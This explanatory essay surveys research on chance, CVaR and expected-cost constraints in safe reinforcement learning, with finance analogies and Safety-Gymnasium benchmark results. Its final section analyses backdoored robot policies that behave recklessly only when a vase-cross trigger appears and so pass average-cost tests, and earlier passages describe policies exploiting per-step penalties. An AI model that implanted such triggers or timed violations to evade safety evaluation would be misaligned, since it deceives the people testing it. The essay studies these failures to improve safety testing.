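The best policy under a chance constraint can stop avoiding violations partway through a run. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) study systems that must stay inside a safe region for an entire run with at least a given probability. They add one bit of memory, which records whether the run has left the region, and prove that an optimal policy mixes two deterministic policies that use this bit. In the Lagrangian version of the problem, the policy receives a bonus of λ for finishing a run safely. After the first violation it can no longer earn the bonus, so it optimises its other objective as if there were no constraint.

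Schmid and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed, subject to random disturbances, and tries to stay close to a target. They compared the optimal policy with one from an earlier method that penalises every unsafe step, as an expected-cost constraint does. They tuned both to stay safe in 90% of runs. After entering the unsafe area, the policy from the earlier method tended to leave as fast as possible, while the optimal policy kept driving through. The optimal policy's average total squared distance from the target was 7,260, compared with 7,580 for the other policy. The two policies violated the constraint equally often, so the improvement came from what happened after a violation.

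The advantage was much larger when the safest places were far from the target and only 10% of runs had to be safe. The optimal policy's total was then 1,522, compared with 3,330 for the per-step penalty.

Their second example is a fishery. The aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps, with a 75% chance of keeping the stock at or above 13 units throughout. Below that level the population almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The optimal policy fishes hard early on, and when the risk of collapse becomes high it fishes for whatever remains. Its average catch was 130 units, compared with 122 for a policy penalised for each unsafe step. The penalised policy also exploited its rules by protecting the stock until near the end, when few penalties remained, and then fishing it to collapse. Penalising every unsafe step discourages long violations, but it does not account for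 harm that continues after the episode ends.

Schmid and colleagues conclude that a chance constraint can require a controller to "deliberately fail". They consider the constraint suitable for tasks that restart after each run and repeat indefinitely, and where the constraint no longer matters once it is broken. Managing a fishery does not meet the first condition, because a collapsed fishery does not restart.

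In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) require that, from every safe state, the system has a probability of at least 1 − δ of remaining safe for the next T steps. They prove that some optimal policy chooses between only two actions in each state, by tossing a coin whose bias depends on the state. The proof assumes that the available actions form a closed and bounded set, that the reward, the dynamics and the function defining the safe region are continuous, and that the system has zero probability of just touching the region's boundary.

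The argument resembles the one for mixing policies. In a given state, each action has a value and a probability of staying safe. The optimiser picks the distribution over actions with the highest average value, subject to an average probability of staying safe of at least 1 − δ. This distribution needs at most two actions. If a cautious action is worth 10 and always safe, and a bold one is worth 20 and never safe, the best policy with δ = 0.1 takes the bold action 10% of the time. If the bold action is safe half the time, the policy can take it 20% of the time. When δ is zero, a deterministic policy is enough.

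Because the limit applies from every safe state, a robot that has just seen the sticker must still keep its risk within δ. It can toss a private coin to decide whether to commit a violation, but it cannot save all its violations for the sticker. Per-step constraints also prevent this. Schmid and colleagues' constraint covers the whole run from its starting state, so the robot could use a sticker that appears later, instead of a coin, to decide when to commit violations.

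Shen and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy of this kind exists for expected-cost constraints, and turn the result into a training method. The method trains several policies with an existing algorithm, each with a different tolerance for violations, then uses a linear program to find the best two and how often to use each. The mixture beats every single policy if the best reward a single policy can get is a strictly convex function of the tolerance, so that each increase in tolerance adds more reward than the last. In Safety Gym, the method improved the performance of existing algorithms under the same safety limits. Developers may therefore introduce the coin toss themselves, just to get more reward.

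### Investors with a limit on the chance of loss

Finance has a longer record of research on people who optimise against risk limits. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) consider a risk-averse investor who maximises expected utility from final wealth. A VaR limit requires wealth to stay above some floor with probability at least 1 − δ. The investor can trade continuously in a market where any payoff can be bought.

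Insurance that pays out in a market crash is especially expensive, because money is scarce then. The optimal strategy divides the possible outcomes into three groups:

- In good markets, the investor behaves much like one without a limit.
- In moderately bad markets, the investor buys enough insurance to end exactly at the floor.
- In the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly δ, the investor buys no insurance at all.

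The insurance for moderately bad markets costs money, which leaves less wealth in both of the other groups. Large losses, when they occur, are therefore larger than they would have been without the limit. Which markets count as the worst depends only on δ and the cost of insurance in each market, not on the investor's preferences or initial wealth.

Near the deadline, if the market is close to the boundary between the last two groups, the investor may hold more stock than an investor without a limit would. Wealth ends at the floor if prices rise, but if they fall, the outcome is among the small share for which the limit allows a loss of any size.

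This effect is fairly small in Basak and Shapiro's calculations, where the limit made losses in the worst markets between 1% and 10% larger. The investor's own dislike of losses still restrains the strategy where the limit doesn't.

They propose limiting the expected size of the shortfall below the floor instead, with each shortfall weighted by the price of money in that market. The investor then buys partial insurance against the worst markets and loses less there than without a limit. Using an unweighted average, which is an expected-cost constraint with the shortfall as the cost, gives similar results.

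Losses in the worst markets often differed greatly between the two limits. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and δ = 0.05, they were almost twice as large under the VaR limit as under an expected-shortfall budget of 1% of initial wealth. This budget covers shortfalls below the floor in all outcomes, so it is not a CVaR limit. Across all the cases calculated, this ratio ranged from 1.01 to 16, and it was highest for the least risk-averse investors. That matters for a trained policy because its reward may include no risk aversion at all.

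### Traders who are indifferent to extreme losses

Traders with limited liability have little reason to avoid extreme losses, because somebody else bears them. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, describe such a trader by a condition on the utility u of a payoff x. For all sufficiently large losses,

u(x) > −c|x|^η, with c > 0 and 0 < η < 1.

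Displeasure may grow with the loss, but less than proportionally. With η = 1/2, a loss 100 times as large feels at most about ten times as bad. Limited liability always satisfies the condition because it sets a lower bound on utility.

They prove that a CVaR limit then makes no difference to the expected utility that the trader can attain. Since a CVaR limit is stricter than a VaR limit at the same level, a VaR limit makes no difference either. The proof uses a payoff with only two values, a gain g with probability 1 − p and a loss M with probability p. If the worst fraction α of outcomes may lose at most d on average, the largest permitted loss is

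M = (αd + (α − p)g)/p.

Suppose α = 0.1, d = 25 and g = 100. At p = 0.001, the trader can lose 12,400, and at p = 0.00001, about 1.25 million. With c = 1 and η = 1/2, the possibility of the loss reduces expected utility by at most p√M, which is 0.11 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. As p approaches zero, the loss grows without limit but its effect on expected utility disappears, leaving the trader with the utility of a nearly certain gain. The same construction works for any larger g.

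The trader also has to pay for that gain, and can do so by selling crash insurance, a promise to pay M in an extremely rare crash. As p shrinks, the expected payout, pM, stays close to 12.5, but buyers pay an ever larger multiple of it. With a small enough p, the proceeds can pay for any gain. This relies on two assumptions that Armstrong and Brigo make about the market. The first is that it is complete, meaning the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a fixed price per unit, however large the quantity. The second is that the price of money in the worst outcomes, relative to their probability, rises without limit as those outcomes become rarer. The Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, satisfies both assumptions whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate.

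Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that complete markets are an idealisation, and they expect outcomes in a real market to be very bad rather than infinitely bad. They argue that risk managers who rely on CVaR limits should explain which features of real markets make those limits effective.

### Two replies from finance

One response is to penalise large losses more than proportionally, as the exponential constraint and Armstrong and Brigo's power penalty do. If the penalty raises losses to a power γ greater than one, its expected value for the payoff above is pM^γ. With γ = 2, this rises from about 154,000 at p = 0.001 to about 15.6 million at p = 0.00001, so a fixed limit soon rules the payoff out. Even with γ = 1.1, it rises from 32 to 51 over the same range. Armstrong and Brigo prove that if a trader's expected utility grows without limit along a series of portfolios, the risk manager's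 penalty does too. The proof assumes that prices in the worst outcomes do not rise too fast, and that a finite amount of money cannot bring the trader arbitrarily close to the highest possible utility. Both conditions hold in the Black–Scholes model if the trader's utility from gains has no upper bound.

Another reply is to apply the limit throughout the trading period instead of only to the final result. Armstrong and Brigo cite work by Cuoco, He and Issaenko in which a VaR limit performs better when the risk manager keeps recalculating it with new information, although that work assumes ordinary risk-averse investors. The mechanism is simple for a trader who can hold only a stock and cash. Let Π be the amount in the stock, σ its annual volatility, m its annual return above the interest rate, and Δ the time until the next check in years. If returns over that time are roughly normal, CVaR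 for the worst 10% is about

Π(1.76σ√Δ − mΔ).

Capping this quantity also limits Π. With 20% volatility, an 8% excess return, daily checks and a limit of 25, the trader can hold about 1,140 in stock. To produce a huge loss in a very narrow range of outcomes, the trader would need a much larger position at some point, which the daily limit rules out.

The protection fails if the trader can also trade options. Each day, the trader can buy an option with a tiny probability of a huge loss before the next check and still satisfy that day's CVaR limit. Frequent checks therefore work only if the trader cannot concentrate a loss between one check and the next.

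Sudden price jumps complicate both sides of the argument. They prevent a trader who holds only the stock from adjusting positions smoothly enough to reproduce every payoff, so the complete-market assumption fails unless suitable options are available. But jumps can also cause losses between checks. If the stock falls by 30% overnight, a holding of 1,140 loses 342, nearly 14 times the limit of 25. If this happens on one day in 1,000, including it raises CVaR for the worst 10% by only about 3. A trigger that appears mid-episode resembles a jump because it can raise the robot's expected cost from almost nothing to 1,000 in a single step.

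### From traders to trained policies

The condition on the trader's utility carries over easily. If the reward measures only task progress, higher cost doesn't reduce it, so cost affects the policy only through the constraint. In this respect, the robot is more like the trader with limited liability than Basak and Shapiro's cautious investor.

A trader can make a rare loss as large as necessary, but the robot's cost cannot exceed 1,000 per episode. *On the inadequacy of VaR-based risk management* (2014) finds that risk-seeking traders under a VaR limit take on risk of the same order as the bound when the possible outcomes are bounded, and that their risk can be unlimited otherwise. A chance constraint may therefore lead the robot to commit violations at every step of some episodes, but no worse.

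The robot also has no equivalent of a buyer who pays more for insurance against rarer events. A reckless episode earns an extra 10 however rare such episodes are. The limits therefore restrict what the robot can gain, unlike those in Armstrong and Brigo's theorem. Without a constraint, the robot would earn 20 per episode. The expected-cost constraint lowers this to 10.25 and the CVaR constraint to 10.025. Signed costs would make the robot's case more like the trader's, since harmless episodes in the tail could then offset harmful ones as gains offset losses.

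Rarer violations earn less in total, so an optimised policy commits violations as often as the constraint allows. These are therefore easier to find than an attacker's, which may depend on a trigger that appears once in a million episodes. Under the expected-cost constraint, 2.5% of the robot's episodes are reckless, so a test of 100 episodes would miss all of them only 8% of the time. Under the CVaR constraint, a test would need 1,000 episodes to have about the same chance of missing them.

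Basak and Shapiro found that the investor leaves losses uninsured where insurance is most expensive. Similarly, an optimised policy will tend to commit violations where safe behaviour sacrifices the most reward. Suppose driving through the hazards normally earns 2 more reward than going around them. In one episode out of 40, something blocks the detour, and driving through earns 50 more. Driving through incurs a cost of 1,000 in either case.

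The expected-cost constraint permits one reckless episode in 40. Choosing these episodes at random would raise the robot's average reward by 0.08, while being reckless exactly when the detour is blocked raises it by 1.25. There is no longer a tie for the optimal policy, and ordinary optimisation makes the blocked detour a trigger. The Lagrangian method leads to the same policy for any λ between 0.002 and 0.05, because the penalty then outweighs the gain from a violation when the detour is open but not when it is blocked.

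Training may not find this optimum, especially if the condition is very rare. A blocked detour in one episode out of 40 is frequent enough to learn from. If the detour were blocked in only one episode out of 100,000, the violation would add 0.0005 to the average reward, which could easily be lost in the noise of training.

The resulting policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint as long as blocked detours stay that rare. Someone who notices the pattern can raise the average cost from 25 to 1,000 by pushing a box in front of the detour before every episode. The best policy under the CVaR constraint violates in only a tenth of blocked episodes. If it picks those episodes at random, blocking every detour would raise its average cost from 2.5 to 100. Under the almost-sure constraint, the robot would stay out of the hazards and forgo the reward.

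## Whether tail limits can be met while the task is still done

A stricter constraint helps only if training can find a policy that satisfies it and still does the task. In the blocked-detour example, the robot could always satisfy the constraint by giving up some reward. But a learning algorithm can give up the reward and still violate the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming measured how several algorithms perform on simulated robots.

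### What the worst tenth of episodes cost

They trained most policies for a million steps in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym. They ran their 100-episode test on each finished policy, with a new random layout in every episode and no randomness in the robot's choice of actions. As before, episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and the budget was 25. "Tail cost" below means CVaR for the worst 10%.

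In PointGoal1, the robot drives to a series of goals among eight hazards. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) describes PointGoal2 as having ten hazards and ten vases that the robot must not touch. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the right button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. In PointPush1, it pushes a box to a goal.

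SAC-, TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian limit average cost by adding the Lagrangian method to three standard learning algorithms, while FOCOPS and CPO limit it in other ways. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, penalises predicted tail cost. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it, because the worst tenth of episodes adds a tenth of the tail cost to the average.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Tail cost | Share of cost in worst 10% |
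|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
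| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 | 95% |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | about 100% |

The first nine rows are the main comparison of standard algorithms. Their tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but in eight of them the average cost is also over budget. In those eight, the algorithms failed to enforce the expected-cost constraint, which is a different problem from the constraint being too weak. Only CPO on PointGoal1 and the two PointPush1 rows met the average limit but missed the tail limit. These figures are averages over several training runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the average limit.

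The policies that met the average limit incurred most of their cost in the worst tenth of episodes, as did SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, which missed that limit. On PointGoal1, the three policies with high returns incurred about a quarter of their cost in the worst tenth of episodes, while CPO incurred nearly three quarters. But CPO earned a ninth of the reward those three earned, and the PointPush1 policies earned none, so these policies were not accepting rare violations in exchange for reward, which an ideal optimiser would do. A simpler explanation is that a robot that has barely learned the task incurs no cost in most layouts and a high cost when it gets stuck in a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this explanation, though they found that OQ-SAC's highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches.

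### Four stricter methods on the same task

They then tried four ways of tightening the constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. Each run used one random seed.

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a network to predict the worst violation still to come. Some versions use a multiplier to penalise the predicted violation. Others use a gate, so that the robot pursues reward where the network predicts that it can stay safe, and otherwise minimises the predicted violation.
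- Budget in the state (4 runs) follows Sauté RL, which shows the policy how much of its budget remains.
- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) keeps the ordinary Lagrangian method but adjusts λ using a tail measure of the last ten training episodes. One version uses CVaR for the worst 10%, which with ten episodes is simply the costliest one. Another uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
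- A quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty based on the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost rose, return fell towards zero, while tail cost stayed above about 130 and often increased. Tetteh and Fleming ran the full 100-episode test on 17 PointGoal1 policies, including one trained without a constraint, and none had a tail cost within budget. In the methods that use a multiplier, return stayed high only when λ was close to zero, and average cost was then far over budget. On PointButton1, the two multiplier-based methods they tried ended with returns near zero and tail costs between 200 and 420.

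A conflict between safety and reward does not fully explain these results, because the policies that gave up the reward still did not become safe. Younger's planning method assumes that from every starting position some policy never commits a violation. If this holds, a policy with a safe tail exists, even if it earns nothing, and these methods failed to find it. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, so that a penalty on cost also discourages progress, but they say their experiment does not isolate the cause.

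Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) had already described a similar pattern in *SafeDreamer*. They write that when the cost limit is close to zero, Lagrangian methods often either break it or meet it without completing the task. Their alternative learns a model of the environment and uses it to test sequences of actions before acting. The basic version discards sequences whose predicted cost exceeds the limit and favours the most rewarding of the rest. If too few remain, it favours sequences with the lowest predicted cost instead. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks. With a budget of 25, an average cost of 2.5 or less guarantees that the worst 10% of episodes also average within the budget, so this result suggests that the learning method at least partly contributes to the failures.

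### Robots that only have to watch their speed

Tetteh and Fleming used the same budget and test but got very different results on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated animal or walker runs forward and each step above a speed threshold costs 1. Each cell of this table gives the return followed by the tail cost. The WCSAC results come from their own implementation of that algorithm, which assumes normally distributed costs.

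| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC had a safe tail in every run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the average, was safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d.

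SAC-Lagrangian's tails were worst on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but training with a lower average budget made them safe. Its returns were 1,693 on HalfCheetah with a budget of 10 and 1,000 on Hopper with a budget of 5. PPO-Lagrangian also produced a safe tail on Hopper with a budget of 5, but not on HalfCheetah at any budget tested. These budgets are above the 2.5 that would guarantee a safe tail, so the policies must have incurred less cost than their budgets allowed or spread it evenly. Each result comes from a single run.

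Penalising the tail was not essential for OQ-SAC either. A version that penalised average cost instead was safe in every run on both tasks, with returns of 2,948 and 1,246. This version trained for twice as long on HalfCheetah, so the returns there aren't fairly comparable, but on Hopper it had a higher return with the same amount of training. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier separately for each task in all versions, which may explain some of the success.

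These results weaken the case for using CVaR to train agents on such tasks, but not for using it to test them. The problem is already visible in an average cost of 70, like SAC-Lagrangian's on Hopper, and lowering the average budget removed it.

### Safe episodes that also earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when a policy often produces episodes that are both within budget and high in return. Over 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900 in the safe episodes. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the test episodes.

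Part of this pattern is true by definition. If the ten costliest of 100 episodes average at most 25, at least one of them must be within budget, and so must the other 90. If the policy also has a high return, most of those 91 episodes will usually have high returns too. The indicator is therefore most informative about policies that are still unsafe, where it might show whether further training is worthwhile.

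One experiment partly tests whether tail limits can be met while the task is still done. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each number, with the same settings.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
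| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and returns were high, but the tail cost was still over budget. With two hazards, the robot did not learn the task. It stayed within budget in 94 episodes, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116. The share of safe episodes is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the tail. The eight-hazard result is more encouraging, because in a third of layouts the robot was safe and its returns were as high as with one hazard.

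Tetteh and Fleming describe the indicator as associated with tail control, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They controlled the tail only on locomotion tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so any other difference between the two groups could explain the results. Most results also rest on three training runs, with ten tail episodes in each. OQ-SAC's tail cost of 204 on PointPush1, for example, has a standard deviation of 139 across runs. Such estimates are too imprecise to rank algorithms, but most of the navigation tails are so far over budget that sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess.

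### Three more optimistic reports

Other researchers have reported better results on similar navigation tasks. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted into OQ-SAC. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced EVO, which fits a statistical model to the highest costs. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with EVO and others. The four studies differ in how long they trained and in what they measured.

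| Study | Training steps | Runs per result | Episode length | Budget | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming | usually 1 million | usually 3 | 1,000 | 25 | Average of worst 10% |
| McCarthy and colleagues | 5 million | 10 | 400 | 10 | Averages of worst 50% and 25% |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 6 | up to 1,000 | 25 | Mainly average cost during training |
| Chemingui and colleagues | 10 million | 6 | 500 or 1,000 | 25 | Share of episodes within budget late in training |

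ORAC is meant to help a cautious learner find the safe solution, which it might otherwise never discover. It trains several networks to predict reward and cost. While collecting data, it shifts the robot's actions towards those that would be good if reward were at the high end of the predictions and cost at the low end. The finished policy does not include this shift.

McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small maze with two routes. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent cannot see the guard in advance. The long route always costs 4. If the guard appears with probability 0.15, the short route costs 4.7 on average, within the limit of 5, but its worst 5% of outcomes cost 20. A learner that limits CVaR for the worst 5% should therefore take the long route. WCSAC learned to do so in 60% of runs and ORAC in all of them. When the guard appeared only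 10% of the time, these figures fell to 30% and 80%. McCarthy and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to overestimating the long route's cost, which left it taking neither route even though the long route was safe and reached the goal in both settings.

On PointGoal1, ORAC almost exactly met a limit on the worst 25% of episodes, which had an average cost of 10.0 against a budget of 10. Its return was 32.8, compared with 35.1 for SAC-Lagrangian, whose worst 25% had an average cost of 31.0. On PointButton1, ORAC's worst 25% had an average cost of 12.7, slightly over budget, and return fell from 14.6 to 11.2.

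The difference in tail size does not fully explain why Tetteh and Fleming's results are so much worse. Since costs cannot be negative, the worst 10% of ORAC's PointGoal1 episodes can average at most 2.5 times the average of the worst 25%. That upper limit is 25, or 2.5 times the budget, while the lowest ratio for any standard algorithm in Tetteh and Fleming's PointGoal1 comparison was 4.4. Both studies allow the same cost per step, but McCarthy and colleagues trained for longer and made each step cover more simulated time, so the robot made fewer decisions. They also let the multiplier adjust during training, whereas OQ-SAC's was fixed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

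The way an algorithm estimates CVaR also affects how close it comes to meeting a tail limit. McCarthy and colleagues compared two versions of WCSAC on PointButton1, both meant to keep the average cost of the worst 50% of episodes to at most 10. That average was 25.8 with WCSAC's usual estimate and 13.0 with a newer one based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

EVO adds a safety margin to CPO's limit on average cost. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the costs above the average and uses a quantile of this distribution as the margin. Gao and colleagues report no constraint violations after an initial period on the navigation tasks, with returns comparable to CPO's. However, their learning curves plot average cost, so individual episodes may still have exceeded 25. EVO also scored highest on seven of eight tasks on a measure that divides return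 by the sum of a constant and the share of episodes over budget, but the score alone does not show how large that share was.

EVO's margin also depends on average cost, growing while the average is over budget and shrinking while it is under. If the average stays under budget for long enough, the margin disappears, leaving an ordinary expected-cost constraint. EVO would therefore not keep its margin for a policy with a low average cost and a severe tail.

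SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the budget, caps the result at 1, and compares the distribution of these values over recent episodes with a reference distribution chosen in advance. If the difference is small enough, the next update optimizes reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost. Chemingui and colleagues tested SteinGate on Goal tasks, which have randomly placed hazards, and on Circle tasks, where the robot follows a circular path and incurs cost for leaving a marked region. Car tasks use a robot that is harder to steer. Simmer is a variant of Sauté RL that changes the budget gradually during training. Each cell below gives the share of episodes within budget in the last fifth of training, followed by the average return in those episodes.

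| Algorithm | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% / 19.2 | 25.7% / 22.9 | 77.5% / 47.2 | 57.8% / 18.2 |
| EVO | 98.8% / 3.7 | 99.7% / 3.2 | 99.0% / 44.3 | 99.5% / 15.6 |
| Sauté RL | 56.3% / 14.3 | 57.5% / 17.5 | 99.2% / 41.3 | 99.8% / 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8% / 12.3 | 69.8% / 15.6 | 91.5% / 40.8 | 97.7% / 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% / 9.8 | 99.8% / 12.7 | 99.2% / 46.2 | 99.7% / 16.8 |

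On the Circle tasks, SteinGate stayed within budget in over 99% of episodes, and its reward was 2% and 8% lower than CPO's, so navigation alone does not prevent a robot from meeting tail limits while doing the task. On the Goal tasks, SteinGate was equally safe but got only about half of CPO's reward, which fits Tetteh and Fleming's suggestion that hazards in the robot's way make the tail hard to control.

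None of these figures shows that the tail is safe. If the 1.3% of PointGoal1 episodes that went over budget had an average cost above about 192, the worst 10% of episodes would average more than 25 even if every episode within budget had zero cost. SteinGate's cap hides the size of these overruns from the algorithm as well, as a chance constraint would.

Results for particular algorithms also conflict. Gao and colleagues report that EVO outperforms Sauté RL. Chemingui and colleagues found the same on the Circle tasks, but on the Goal tasks EVO earned at most about a quarter of Sauté RL's reward, counting only safe episodes. Poor settings could be the reason, because the published code did not specify some of EVO's settings and Chemingui and colleagues had to choose them.

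CPO's results on PointGoal1 differ even more. In Tetteh and Fleming's test, it had an average cost of 19 and a return of 2.9. In Chemingui and colleagues' much longer training, it had a return of 19.2 in safe episodes but exceeded the cost budget in three quarters of all episodes. Early in training, CPO may look safe on average mainly because it has not yet learned to reach the goals.

### Hard layouts instead of triggers

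None of these experiments involved an attacker or an implanted trigger. Tetteh and Fleming's robots chose their actions without randomness, so their costs varied mainly because some layouts were harder than others. In the maze, the agent cannot see the guard, so it cannot behave differently when the guard is there. The high cost of an unlucky episode comes from the environment, not from the policy responding to a trigger.

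These tails are also much easier to find than a rare trigger, because they show up in 100 ordinary episodes. Even the HalfCheetah policies with a tail cost of zero could contain a trigger that the test missed.

Hard layouts can still help an attacker who chooses the robot's surroundings. For CPO on PointGoal1, the average cost would rise from 19 to 139 if every episode came from the worst tenth. An attacker who knew which layouts caused those episodes could bring about this increase without tampering with the policy.

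## Whether implanted triggers pass an average-cost test

The robots in those navigation tests incurred high costs in layouts that happened to be hard. An attacker who tampers with training can choose which layout triggers the violations. Guo and colleagues built robots with such a trigger and measured their costs when it was present and when it was absent.

### Robots that react to five vases

Guo and colleagues used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CarGoal, PointGoal and AntGoal. In each, a car, a simple point robot or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal on a floor with eight hazards and five vases. The cost budget is 25. The trigger is a cross of vases, with one at the centre of the floor and the other four around it. Vases normally start in random positions, so ordinary episodes almost never contain the trigger.

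Each backdoored policy learned to imitate a cautious policy in ordinary episodes and a reckless one in triggered episodes. The reckless policy was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The cautious policies were trained with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, which all penalise cost. During training, about one episode in n contained the trigger, with n between 5 and 25. Guo and colleagues report averages over 100 episodes for each of the 45 combinations of task, algorithm and n.

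Forty of the 45 policies met the criteria for effectiveness and stealth, meaning that average cost exceeded the budget only with the trigger and the trigger did not lower the reward. The vase arrangement changed the average costs of the nine clean cautious policies by at most about 3, so it does not explain the result by itself.

Take the PointGoal policy based on TRPO-Lagrangian with n = 20. Its average cost was 11.7 without the trigger and 45.3 with it, while its reward rose from 15.5 to 24.0. If a fraction p of episodes contains the trigger, the average cost is

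11.7 + (45.3 − 11.7)p.

If one episode in 20 contains the trigger, the average cost is about 13.4, just over half the budget of 25. The average reaches the budget only when about 40% of episodes contain the trigger.

The other successful policies had very different margins. The PointGoal policy based on TRPO-Lagrangian with n = 10 had an average cost of 24.9 without the trigger, so it would exceed the budget once the trigger appeared in 0.4% of episodes. But 37 of the 40 policies would stay within budget if one episode in 20 were triggered, and all 40 would if one in 1,000 were.

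An average-cost test would have favoured the backdoored policies. Without the trigger, only one of the 45 exceeded the budget, compared with four of the nine clean policies. On PointGoal, the clean TRPO-Lagrangian policy had a reward of 22.5 and an average cost of 28.2. The backdoored version with n = 25 had a reward of 21.2 and an average cost of 15.8, which rose to 38.3 when the vases formed a cross. A buyer who tested both on ordinary episodes would have rejected the clean policy and accepted the backdoored one. Guo and colleagues suggest that their training method lowers costs in ordinary episodes because it also pushes the policy away from reckless actions when the trigger is absent.

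However, the successful policies had modest triggered costs, ranging from 25.3 to 55.2. These were at most 2.2 times the budget, while a robot that violates at every step of a 1,000-step episode incurs 1,000. The reckless policy pursued reward and entered hazards only on the way to the goal. Its average cost on PointGoal was 54.8, so a policy that copied it would not be expected to incur much more. For comparison, the worst tenth of untriggered PointGoal1 episodes in Tetteh and Fleming's tests had average costs of 110 or more. The experiment therefore confirms that a triggered policy can pass an average-cost test, but it does not demonstrate triggered costs as high as such a test allows.

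### What stricter tests would have done

Guo and colleagues did not calculate CVaR. They plotted individual episodes for only one policy, the PointGoal policy based on RCPO with n = 10. Most episodes had costs below the budget without the trigger and above it with the trigger. For the other policies, they report only averages and spreads, which are enough to answer part of the question. They call the spreads variances, but their size fits standard deviations, so the calculations below treat them as standard deviations.

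For the same PointGoal policy with n = 20, untriggered episodes had a mean cost of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 15.5. In any set of 100 costs with that mean and standard deviation, the ten highest average between 25.7 and 58. This average is lowest when 99 episodes cost about 10 each and one costs about 166. If the costs were normally distributed, it would be 39. So the policy would fail a CVaR test for the worst 10% with a budget of 25, even if no test episode contained the trigger.

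CVaR would be at least 35 if the trigger appeared in one episode out of 20. If it appeared in only one out of 1,000, CVaR would be less than half a unit higher than without any trigger, so the rejection would have almost nothing to do with the backdoor.

An almost-sure test gives the same result. Costs that all lie between 0 and 25 cannot have a standard deviation above 12.5, but all 45 backdoored policies had a larger one without the trigger, as did all nine clean policies. The CVaR calculation also gives a tail average above 25 for every policy. Both stricter tests would have kept the backdoored robots out of use, but they would also have rejected every clean alternative.

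The tests would differ more clearly on a policy that behaved better in ordinary episodes. Suppose a robot incurs no cost in ordinary episodes and an average cost of 45.3 in triggered ones. It would pass the expected-cost test if the trigger appeared in up to 55% of episodes, and the CVaR test if it appeared in up to 5.5%. The almost-sure constraint would forbid the policy at any trigger frequency above zero.

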